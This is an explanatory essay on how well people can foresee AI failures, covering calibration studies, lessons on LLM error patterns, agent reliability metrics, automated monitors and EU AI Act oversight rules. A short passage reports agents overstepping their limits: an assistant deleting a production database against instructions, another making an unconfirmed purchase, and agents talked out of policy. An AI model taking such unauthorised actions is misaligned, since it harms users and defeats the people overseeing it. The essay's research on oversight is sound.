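In the counterfactual test, people saw an input, its correct label and the model's prediction, and predicted what the model would do with an altered version of the input. They then repeated the task with an explanation of the original prediction, which could not include the output for the altered version. Hase and Bansal collected 1,103 responses in the forward test and 1,063 in the counterfactual test. They attributed any improvement in the counterfactual test to the explanations, since nothing else changed between rounds. This assumes that seeing the same inputs a second time would not have helped by itself.

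Researchers still use both tests, sometimes in different forms. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), the counterfactual task is to change one attribute of a case so that the AI's output changes. For example, a person might raise a loan applicant's income to turn a refusal into an approval. This tests whether people know which attributes affect the AI's output.

### Explanations that raise confidence more than accuracy

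An LLM's explanation of its answer may not describe how the model reached it. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth tested whether such explanations still help people predict the model's answers. They used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Each of 28 volunteers saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, then predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

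Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 after people saw the explanations, while accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. If 1 meant a pure guess and 5 meant certainty, with equal steps between them, the ratings would correspond to expected accuracies of 78% and 92%. People would then have been overconfident before the explanations and much more so afterwards.

The gain in accuracy amounts to about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. For example, if 57 predictions changed for the better between the phases and 43 for the worse, a split at least that uneven would occur about 19% of the time even with explanations that had no effect.

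Hong and Roth wrote the follow-up questions in seven ways, and accuracy depended far more on the type of question than on the explanations:

| Follow-up question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a quantifier, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Adds relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
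| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Reverses an assumption | 36% | 40% |

On questions that reversed an assumption, people did worse than chance, so their expectations about GPT-4 were wrong, not just vague. The explanations did little to correct those expectations.

Participants' written reasons suggest why the explanations helped with some questions and not others. One explanation mentioned that a national programme gives eligible pupils free or reduced-price lunches, and a participant used this to predict the answer to a follow-up about school lunches. Others found that the explanation didn't mention the condition that had changed. Some took an irrelevant detail as a clue. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

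Hong and Roth also gave the task to two LLM judges. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by an average of about 31 percentage points and the stronger judge's by about 15, far more than the 2 points for people. The judges could decline to predict, so some of this increase may have come from guessing more often. On the questions people had answered, an LLM judge agreed with the person's prediction only about 60% of the time. LLM judges are cheaper than human participants, but these results give little reason to use them instead in research on what people can predict.

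### When people predict complex systems well

People can sometimes predict a complex system without any explanation. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,250 people on 25 algorithms that ranked political posts from social media. Each participant saw a feed ranked by one algorithm, without being told how the algorithm worked. They then practised with feedback, predicting which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, before taking a test without feedback.

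Popowski and colleagues proposed that people can predict an algorithm if the concept it uses is available (it comes easily to mind), compact (people can think of it as a single idea) and aligned (people and the algorithm apply it in the same way). Participants' predictions were 85% accurate on average for the five algorithms that met all three conditions, and 54% accurate for the other 20, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

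An algorithm's complexity made little difference to how well people could predict it. One of the five predictable algorithms used GPT-4o to rate how well each post was written, and another used a deep learning model to detect severe toxicity. An algorithm that simply counted first-person pronouns was among the hard ones to predict, because few people thought to look for pronouns. The rule about an odd number of marines is a similar case.

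Participants' main difficulty was finding the rule their algorithm used. Those who described it exactly were right 97.5% of the time, compared with 55% for those whose description was entirely wrong. Among people assigned to algorithms that did not use likes, views or other engagement, 44% thought that engagement mattered.

The statistical analysis allows for differences between participants but not between algorithms within a category, so it probably overstates how certain the result is for new algorithms. The raw scores are more convincing, because all five algorithms that met the conditions scored at least 79.6% and none of the other 20 scored above 61.6%. If the conditions were unrelated to predictability, the chance of those five taking the top five places would be 1 in 53,130. The scores are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because each test pair contained posts that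 the algorithm ranked far apart.

Popowski and colleagues warn that predicting an algorithm's errors is a different task from predicting its outputs. Someone who expects a program to label every photograph of a dog or cat correctly might predict 95% of its outputs but none of its errors. To predict the errors, people would need to find a rule for which photographs it gets wrong, and that rule may meet none of the three conditions.

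### What readers infer from an answer

An LLM's explanation can also affect how confident people are that its answer is right. In a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Steyvers and colleagues compared readers' confidence in LLM answers with the models' own internal confidence, which readers cannot see. Their "calibration gap" is the difference between these two levels of confidence, and their "discrimination gap" is the difference between how well readers and the model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

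Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 96% confident in 50 of its answers, and 48 of those are right. It is 56% confident in the other 50, and 28 of those are right. Its confidence scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.77. If all 100 explanations are worded with equal confidence, a reader might give every answer an 85% chance of being right. The reader would then overestimate the model's 76% accuracy by nine points and have an AUC of 0.5, because the wording would not show which answers were less reliable.

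UC Irvine reports that people generally overestimated the accuracy of LLM answers. Steyvers and colleagues then tested explanations worded with different degrees of certainty. Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence narrowed both gaps for all three LLMs, although readers' confidence was generally still less well calibrated than the model's. In the example, tentative wording on the second half might lead the reader to give 95% to the first half and 70% to the second. The reader's AUC would then equal the model's, even though 70% is still too high.

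An explanation's wording can convey only what the model's confidence already reveals. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* cites a method that asks the model the same question several times and measures how much the meaning of its answers varies. The method's average AUC was 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. In a separate illustration, a system with well-calibrated confidence reduces its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding its least certain answers, which include more than half of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, 75 of them right, it would keep at most about 37 right ones and 2 wrong ones.

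### Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones

Better discrimination can help a user more than better accuracy. Suppose a user is right 55% of the time working alone. One AI is right 66% of the time, but its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. The user does best by always following it, and is then right 66% of the time. A second AI is right only 55% of the time, but its confidence always shows when it is wrong. Out of every 100 questions, the user can accept its 55 right answers and answer the other 45 alone, getting about 25 of those right, for a total of about 80.

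This advantage depends on the user's own ability. A user who answers 24% of the remaining questions correctly would get about 66 right in total, the same as with the more accurate AI. A less able user would do better with the more accurate AI.

Li and Steyvers (2025) call the discrimination of an AI's confidence "metacognitive sensitivity", and worked out its value when it is imperfect. They applied the bell-curve model described earlier to the AI's confidence, written as log odds, with the centres for right and wrong answers *d* standard deviations apart. As with *d′*, the AUC determines *d*. If the person is right with probability *h* on every question and the AI with probability *a*, the person should follow the AI whenever its confidence implies at least an *h* chance of being right. Their combined accuracy is:

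*h*[*a*Φ(*r*) + (1 − *a*)Φ(*r* + *d*)] + *a*[1 − Φ(*r*)]

where *r* = [ln(*h*/(1 − *h*)) − ln(*a*/(1 − *a*))]/*d* − *d*/2. Here Φ(*r*) is the share of the AI's right answers whose confidence is too low to follow, and Φ(*r* + *d*) is the same share for its wrong answers. The first part of the formula counts the questions the person answers correctly alone, and the second counts the AI's right answers that the person accepts.

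Li and Steyvers tested this with 110 people, who judged which of four colours was the most common among moving dots. On each of 100 trials, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise their own. The last column below applies the formula to a person who is right 55% of the time alone, the average for all participants:

| AI's accuracy | AUC of AI's confidence | People alone | People with AI | Formula |
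|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

The less accurate AI helped people more with an AUC of 0.99 than the AI that was right 66% of the time did with an AUC of 0.50, 0.76 or 0.89. People in every group came within about four points of the formula, which describes someone who uses the confidence scores perfectly. They found out the right answer after every trial, so they could learn what the scores meant.

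An AUC of 0.99 is far better than LLMs usually achieve. The method based on repeated answers averages 0.79. Judging by the table, final accuracy at that level would be about 70%, only a few points above the result with uninformative confidence. The experiment also measured the accuracy of final answers rather than the accuracy of forecasts of correctness.

### Matching AI confidence to human confidence

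A confidence score is also more useful if it adds to what the person already knows. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) studied this with a card game. Players saw 21 of the 65 red and black cards in a pile, then guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile and estimated the chance that it was red. The AI then gave its own estimate, and players could revise both answers. They earned £0.12 for each point they finished with.

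The AI was perfectly calibrated in the three main groups of about 100 players each, but the groups differed in which 21 cards players saw. Suppose the AI gives a 62% chance of red for two piles, one with 30 red cards and one with 50. In one group, the sample was biased towards red cards for the first pile and black cards for the second. A player would typically see about 15 red cards out of 21 from the first pile and 11 from the second, so they would be more confident of red for the pile that was mostly black. Because the AI gives 62% for both piles, they would have no reason to change their mind after seeing its prediction.

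Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measure this problem with the maximum alignment error, which is the largest drop in the actual chance of red from one situation to another in which neither the person's nor the AI's confidence in red is lower. In the example, the AI's confidence stays at 62% and the player's rises, yet the actual chance of red falls from 77% to 46%, so the error is 0.31. A sensible person becomes more willing to guess red as either confidence rises, so they can't make the best guess for both piles.

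The measured error was 0.20 in the group with misleading samples and 0.06 in a group with unbiased ones. It was 0.10 in a third group, where the samples exaggerated the difference between the pile and the AI's estimate. When their first guess was not the better colour, players in the second and third groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to correct it than players in the first. The AI's answer was more likely to differ from a player's mistaken guess in these two groups, whereas in the first group it tended to contain the same mistake.

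The researchers also tried to correct the AI's confidence for the group with misleading samples. They used data from another 302 people to find how often the card was red at each combination of the AI's confidence and the player's, then adjusted the AI's estimate to match. This reduced the maximum alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, but players chose the better colour only about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong when the player's first guess was already the better colour and weak otherwise.

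The correction divided players' confidence into only four bands. In the example, a player who saw 15 red cards out of 21 would be about 71% confident, and one who saw 11 would be about 52% confident. Both fall in the same band, so the correction could not distinguish between the two piles. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger benefit from more data or from dividing the AI's confidence more finely. In most real uses, an AI would also have to ask people how confident they were before adjusting its own estimate.

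### Teaching people a system's weaknesses

Lessons about a system's weaknesses, unlike most explanations and confidence scores, can help people before the system answers. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) developed a way to produce these lessons automatically. A program finds groups of questions that an AI answers badly, an LLM describes each group, and the descriptions become guidelines such as "do not use the LLM for linear equations in one variable". People study the guidelines and practise applying them.

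*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) reports that after the lessons, people classified images more accurately with the help of an image-recognition program, but did not answer MMLU questions more accurately with the help of GPT-3.5. Stringham and colleagues investigated whether the MMLU result was due to a lack of patterns worth teaching, poor descriptions of the patterns, or the way Mozannar and colleagues measured success.

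They judge a pattern by two numbers:

coverage = (errors that fit the pattern) / (all errors)

error ratio = (errors that fit the pattern) / (right answers that fit the pattern)

For example, the 30 tasks that Forecaster B flagged included 15 of the system's 20 failures and 15 successes. A pattern that described exactly those tasks would have coverage of 75% and an error ratio of 1. If someone predicts failure whenever a task fits the pattern, coverage is the share of failures they foresee. A pattern such as "complex problems" could cover nearly every error but have a low error ratio, because the system also solves many complex problems.

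Stringham and colleagues treated a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning that the LLM failed on at least a third of the questions that fit the pattern. The right cut-off depends on how much the user gains from a right answer (*g*) and loses from a wrong one (*l*). The threshold rule given earlier implies that the user should avoid questions with an error ratio above *g*/*l*. A cut-off of 0.5 therefore suits a user who loses twice as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one. For a user who loses nine times as much, the cut-off should be about 0.11.

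Patterns worth teaching did exist. On MMLU's health questions, two subjects met the cut-off and covered 36.7% of GPT-3.5's errors. On its mathematics questions, all five subjects met it, so the lesson would be to avoid using GPT-3.5 for mathematics. When school mathematics problems were sorted by the skill each one tests, five skills met the cut-off and covered 37.6% of GPT-3.5's errors. For GPT-4o, only one skill met it and covered 11.2% of the errors, so someone who learned that pattern perfectly would still miss almost nine in ten.

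The automatic descriptions were less satisfactory. Stringham and colleagues used an LLM to score how well generated descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The method that Mozannar and colleagues used never averaged above 3.25, and descriptions that scored 3 often left out something important. Giving GPT-4o all the failed questions and asking what they had in common often worked better. On the MMLU mathematics questions, this approach scored about 4.5, compared with 2.4 for the earlier method.

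### Better forecasts without better answers

Stringham and colleagues then repeated the teaching part of the MMLU study with 20 people. They reused the questions and descriptions from Mozannar and colleagues, and added questions that matched none of the descriptions. Participants said whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, rather than answering them as in the earlier study, and the researchers scored how well these choices predicted the AI's failures. Participants then studied the AI's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same 20 questions again.

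Eighteen of the 20 people improved. The effect size (Cohen's *d*) was 0.88, with a *p*-value of 0.0009. Given the sample size, these figures imply that *d* is the average improvement divided by the standard deviation of the improvements. Participants without graduate-level training in computer science gained an average of 20 percentage points, and the others gained 11.

People can get better at forecasting failure without giving more right answers. Suppose an LLM gets 70 of 100 questions right, and 40 of the questions fit a pattern on which it is right only half the time. Someone who has learned the pattern answers those 40 alone and lets the LLM answer the other 60, of which it gets 50 right. They now foresee 20 of the LLM's 30 failures. But the number of right answers they and the LLM give together depends on how well they do alone:

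| Person's accuracy on the 40 questions | Right answers without the lesson | Right answers with the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 | 62 |
| 50% | 70 | 70 |
| 80% | 70 | 82 |

A person who knows little about the subject can therefore learn the lesson perfectly and still give fewer right answers by acting on it. They would do better to ask a colleague or look the answer up, but they can't do either in an experiment that offers only two choices.

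This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't establish that the choice of measure caused the different results. Stringham and colleagues did not measure combined accuracy in their own participants, who may have differed in other ways from those in the earlier study. The same descriptions improved people's forecasts, which also makes it less likely that poor descriptions were the cause.

The improvement could have other causes, because participants judged the same questions twice and no control group did so without the lesson. The researchers recruited doctoral students in language processing and their friends after online workers in a pilot study gave nonsensical reasons and misunderstood instructions. Participants' choices about using the AI, like the paid choices described earlier, also reflect more than their forecasts.

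Teaching also made some forecasts worse. Accuracy in anticipating failures fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning, with smaller falls on statistics and anatomy. It rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics and from 13% to 87% on general facts. Each figure depends on few answers, because each person had 20 questions spread over 15 categories. Stringham and colleagues suggest that where accuracy fell, people had applied descriptions to questions that didn't clearly fit them.

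## What the measurements imply for human oversight

Learning a system's weaknesses takes time, whether people are taught them or discover them from its failures. The benefit to an overseer depends on how they use their forecasts, and is easiest to calculate when they can check only some of the system's outputs.

In the earlier example, a system fails on 20 of 100 tasks, and Forecaster B flags 30 tasks, 15 of which fail. If an overseer has time for 30 checks and spends them on the flagged tasks, 5 errors remain. If they check 30 tasks at random, they find 6 errors on average and leave 14. They would have to check 75 random tasks to leave 5 on average.

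These figures assume that a check always finds an error if there is one, but Zhou and colleagues found that people often accept wrong answers. If checkers catch only 60% of the errors in the tasks they check, checking the flagged tasks leaves 11 errors and checking at random leaves about 16.

The value of the flags also depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose an overseer loses 1 unit for each check and *L* units for each error that gets through. Half of the flagged tasks fail, so checking them is worthwhile if *L* is above 2. One in 14 of the other tasks fails, so checking those is worthwhile only if *L* is above 14. If *L* is 5, an overseer without the flags loses 100 units whether they check everything or nothing. With the flags, they lose 30 units to checks and 25 to errors, a total of 55. If *L* is 20, they should check everything, so the flags help only if they don't have time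 to do that.

### When failures are rare

A system that people trust with important work may fail much less often than one time in five. Suppose it fails on 10 of 1,000 tasks, and B is as skilled as before, with a hit rate of 81% and 75% of failures foreseen. B now flags about 193 tasks. Only 7.5 of them, or about 4%, are failures. If *r* is the failure rate, *F* the share of failures foreseen and *H* the hit rate, then:

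share of flagged tasks that fail = *rF* / [*rF* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *H*)]

With *F* and *H* held constant, the results for 1,000 tasks are:

| Failure rate | Tasks flagged | Failures among them | Share of flagged tasks that fail | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 300 | 150 | 50% | 50 |
| 5% | 216 | 37.5 | 17% | 12.5 |
| 1% | 193 | 7.5 | 4% | 2.5 |
| 0.1% | 188 | 0.75 | 0.4% | 0.25 |

When the system fails on 1% of tasks, the flags still help a lot in finding errors. Checking the 193 flagged tasks leaves 2.5 errors on average, while checking 193 random tasks leaves about 8. But the overseer reads about 25 right answers for every wrong one, compared with one right answer for every wrong one when the system failed on 20% of tasks. Someone who reads flagged answers all morning and finds nothing wrong may start to skim them instead of checking them properly.

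B could flag fewer tasks by waiting for stronger signs of trouble. If B wrongly flagged only 2% of the successes, with the same *d′* of 1.56, the number of flags would fall to about 23. About 14% of those would be failures, but B would miss roughly 7 of the 10 failures. To flag 75% of the failures and be right about half the flags, B would need a *d′* of about 3.1. Even with a very informative confidence score, people in the standard condition of *Learning to Trust* reached only about 2.2.

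### The cost of measuring foresight

An organisation that relies on an overseer's forecasts needs to know how good they are. If the overseer foresees a share *F* of failures, and the test includes *n* independent failures, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

1.96 × √(*F*(1 − *F*)/*n*)

Measuring a 75% share of failures to within 10 points takes about 72 failures. A system that fails on 1% of tasks produces that many in 7,200 tasks. Halving the margin to 5 points quadruples both numbers, to 288 failures and 28,800 tasks.

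Making 7,200 forecasts takes 60 hours at half a minute each. Someone must also check whether the system was right on every task, which would take another 1,200 hours at ten minutes each.

The failures also have to be independent. If all 72 were on date questions, we would learn whether the overseer knows the system is bad at dates, but almost nothing about whether they would foresee its other errors. Asking 72 people to forecast the same failure measures how many people foresee that failure, not what share of failures each person foresees.

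A developer can reduce the work by collecting 72 known failures once, mixing them with 72 successes and giving the same 144 tasks to every overseer. Finding the failures still takes about 7,200 marked answers, but only one organisation has to do this. Overseers who notice that the AI fails half the test tasks may flag tasks more readily than they would at work, which would inflate the share of failures foreseen but should affect *d′* less. If an update fixes some of the collected failures and introduces others, the developer has to search again.

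### Agents that work for hours

An AI agent may take hundreds of actions before it finishes a task, and a single forecast per task doesn't show when or how the run might fail. Suppose two agents each fail on 40 of 100 five-hour runs. The first agent's failures all happen in the first ten minutes, when it misreads the request. The second agent's failures are spread evenly over the five hours. An overseer who checks each run after ten minutes could catch all 40 of the first agent's failures, but only about one of the second agent's. A forecast of 60% success is equally accurate for both agents, even though they need different supervision.

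An agent can also approach the same task differently from one run to the next. Rabanser and colleagues found that the kinds of action an agent took were much more consistent across runs than the order in which it took them. The amount of computing it used also varied widely, especially on general research tasks. Someone who has watched one successful run may therefore know roughly what the agent will do next time but not when, which makes it harder to decide when to check on it.

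Many of the 15 models did worse when they received the same instructions in different words, though most coped well when the researchers made tools time out or return errors. A person who has learned what an agent can do with their own phrasing may therefore be bad at predicting how it will perform for a colleague who phrases requests differently.

Rabanser and colleagues treat predictability as one part of an agent's reliability, alongside consistency, robustness and safety. They define it as how well an agent's stated confidence indicates its actual performance. Their overall predictability score is one minus the Brier score of the confidence ratings that agents give after finishing. Human foresight is a person's forecast, usually made before the run, when the agent has not yet given a rating.

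A system whose errors are easier for people to foresee can even get a lower predictability score. Suppose one system fails on every date question and always states 99% confidence. It would score about 0.80, although anyone who knew about its trouble with dates could foresee every error. Nobody could foresee the errors of a system that fails at random, but it would score 0.84 if it always stated 80% confidence.

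The engineering practices that inspired the measure are closer to human foresight than the measure itself is. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which models thousands of ways a reactor could fail. People must work out these failures beforehand, whether or not the reactor's instruments would report them.

An agent can cause harmful side effects while completing its task correctly. Among the incidents that Rabanser and colleagues list, Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database against its instructions, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A forecast of whether the agent's result will be correct doesn't cover such actions. Suppose an agent gets the right result on 90 of 100 runs, and breaks a rule on 3 of those 90 and on 2 of the other 10. An overseer who predicted every wrong result and inspected only those runs would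 find 2 of the 5 violations. The overseer would also need to forecast whether the agent will break a rule.

To measure violations, Rabanser and colleagues had an LLM read the full record of each simulated customer-service run. It looked for wrong charges or refunds, unauthorised changes, missing identity checks and cases where a customer had talked the agent out of following a policy. The newest models broke the fewest rules, and wrong amounts were the most common violation. The safety score combines how often an agent breaks rules with how serious the violations are:

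safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average severity)

Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a moderate one and 1 for a serious one. An agent that does serious harm on 1% of runs therefore gets the same safety score, 0.99, as one that commits minor violations on 4%. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging can hide rare disasters. But the safety score is itself an average, so an overseer should look at the frequency and severity of violations separately, which the researchers also report.

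Testing forecasts of violations would take even more agent time than testing forecasts of errors. If an agent broke a rule on one run in 1,000, collecting 72 violations would take about 72,000 runs, or 360,000 hours at five hours a run.

### Can checks replace foresight?

Foresight is hard to acquire and expensive to measure, which raises the question of whether overseers need it. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with good average performance is still of limited use if people can't anticipate when it will fail. But they also point out that coding assistants became popular despite being unreliable, because a person reviews the code before it takes effect. This suggests that overseers can do without foresight as long as something catches the errors in time, such as a human check, an automated monitor or a program that predicts which answers are wrong.

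Human checking works well when it is much quicker than doing the task. Suppose a task takes a person *t* hours by hand and checking the system's answer takes *c* hours. If the system has probability *p* of being right, and the person redoes any task it gets wrong, delegating the task takes *c* + (1 − *p*)*t* hours on average. This is less than *t* only if *c* is less than *pt*. For the 100 tasks in the earlier example, if each takes ten hours by hand, the total hours are:

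| Hours to check one answer | Do everything by hand | Delegate everything and check every answer | Do B's 30 flagged tasks by hand, delegate and check the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 300 | 420 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 800 | 770 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 910 |

B's forecasts don't help when a check takes an hour, because trying the system on every task and checking the results takes less time than holding back the tasks B expects it to fail. If a check takes eight hours, delegating every task saves no time, so the system is worth using only for someone who can predict some of its failures.

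The table assumes that checks catch every error. If they catch only half, delegating everything leaves 10 errors, while doing the flagged tasks by hand and delegating the rest leaves 2.5, provided the person does the flagged tasks correctly. On work that is difficult to verify, such as a long legal analysis, predicting failures can therefore reduce errors as well as save time. It is less useful if nobody can do the flagged tasks by hand, since the choice is then between leaving them undone and accepting answers that may be wrong.

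Automated monitors are usually cheaper than human checks, and they can interrupt an agent before it finishes. They are best suited to violations that are easy to recognise even when the final result is hard to judge. For example, a program can detect that an agent is about to delete a database without assessing whether the agent's report on it would have been accurate. Monitors also make mistakes, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge of the LLM that judged their customer-service runs.

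Adding a second monitor helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. Two monitors that each miss 25% of errors will together miss about 6% if their mistakes are independent, but still 25% if both miss the same ones. Measuring this overlap requires a set of known errors, just as testing a person does. An organisation that relies on a monitor instead of an overseer's ability to predict errors therefore still needs someone who knows where the monitor fails.

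Programs that predict whether an answer is right can also reduce the number of human checks. Xiao and colleagues measured coverage, the share of answers a user can keep, for a user who tolerates a 5% error rate. Their predictor gave 30.0% more coverage than Llama 3 70B's own confidence scores and 10.8% more than a predictor trained on the results of only one model.

These programs learn from answers that someone has marked. Xiao and colleagues could mark theirs quickly, using a model that had access to the answer key. If an expert needed an hour to verify each answer, marking 10,000 would take more than five years of full-time work. Recalibrating an existing predictor for a new set of questions took about 700 marked answers, which would require 700 hours at the same rate. That recalibration worked for a move from academic questions to trivia, which is weak evidence about whether it would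 work for a move to legal analysis.

A predictor's skill may also depend on knowing the right answer. When Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B could both see Llama's answers, Qwen was better at predicting which were right, but it had no such advantage when both saw only the questions. Xiao and colleagues attribute the advantage to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects. If they are right, a predictor would lose that part of its skill on questions that no available model can answer.

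When answers are hard to verify, people also find it harder to predict where a system will fail. People learn where a system fails by finding out that it was wrong, and researchers need the same information to score people's predictions. Without it, an overseer has to generalise from tasks that are easier to verify, and the small experiment by Vafa and colleagues suggests that people's generalisations fit LLMs less well than they fit other people.

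The case for predicting when an AI system will fail is strongest when its work can be verified but verification is expensive. An organisation can then afford to verify enough examples to learn where the system fails, but not every output. The case is also strong when an action is irreversible and no monitor can reliably block it. Overseers can manage with little foresight when checks are cheap and timely. If nobody can verify the answers at any price, an overseer may still judge them well, but nobody can show that this is so.

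### What the EU AI Act requires

European law will soon require that overseers of some AI systems can understand what those systems can't do. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended up to July 2026. Providers must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

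- "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations of the high-risk AI system"
- "duly monitor its operation", which includes detecting and addressing "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance"

Under the same paragraph, overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. They must also be able to interpret outputs correctly, override them and stop the system.

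Article 14 doesn't mention forecasts or specify how well an overseer must understand the system. A doctor who knows that a program is less accurate for rare diseases understands one of its limitations, even if they can't predict which patients it will misdiagnose. But the article also requires that overseers be able to decide not to use the system "in any particular situation". They can hardly make that decision well without some idea of whether the system is likely to fail in that situation.

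These requirements don't apply yet. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices. Both dates appear in the amending law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, and in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

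Technical standards could specify how to test an overseer's understanding. According to the JRC, the European Commission's research service, a system that follows a European harmonised standard will be legally presumed to comply with the Act once the standard is published in the EU's Official Journal. The standard for human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN, the German standards institute, published its edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August, and the public could comment on it until 7 October.

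The draft's contents list includes "Testing for automation bias" and "Training material for designated persons". It has no heading for a test of whether overseers understand the system's capacities and limitations, although a clause under another heading could contain one. In February 2026, VDE, a German engineering association, expected an earlier draft to cover the competence that instructions for use should require of overseers, but such a requirement would not by itself test whether overseers have that competence.

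Other documents on the subject are advisory. The Serbian standards institute's entry for the draft international standard ISO/IEC DIS 42105 (ISS, *Information technology*, 2025) describes it as guidance. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a guide to human oversight that is not legally binding. As of October 2026, then, no harmonised standard in force requires a test of an overseer's understanding.

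*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check compliance. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has received adequate training on the system's limitations. This requires few resources, but an overseer can attend the training and learn nothing. Or researchers could watch overseers monitor a system for a set period and record whether they notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override the system correctly. Langer and colleagues suggest that an auditor could start with the checklist and move on to observation if the results are unclear.

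They also warn that trials need expertise and money, that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat the trials after an update or a change of staff. But they argue that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

A trial of this kind tests monitoring more directly than understanding. A doctor who can diagnose patients unaided might reject every wrong recommendation without knowing where the program tends to fail. Asking overseers to predict whether each output will be correct before they see it would measure that knowledge separately, and would add only a few seconds to each case. The trial would need about 72 independent failures to estimate the share that overseers foresee to within 10 percentage points. A small firm may never see that many. The provider could collect them from all its customers,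 but the shared test would include cases that some customers never encounter.
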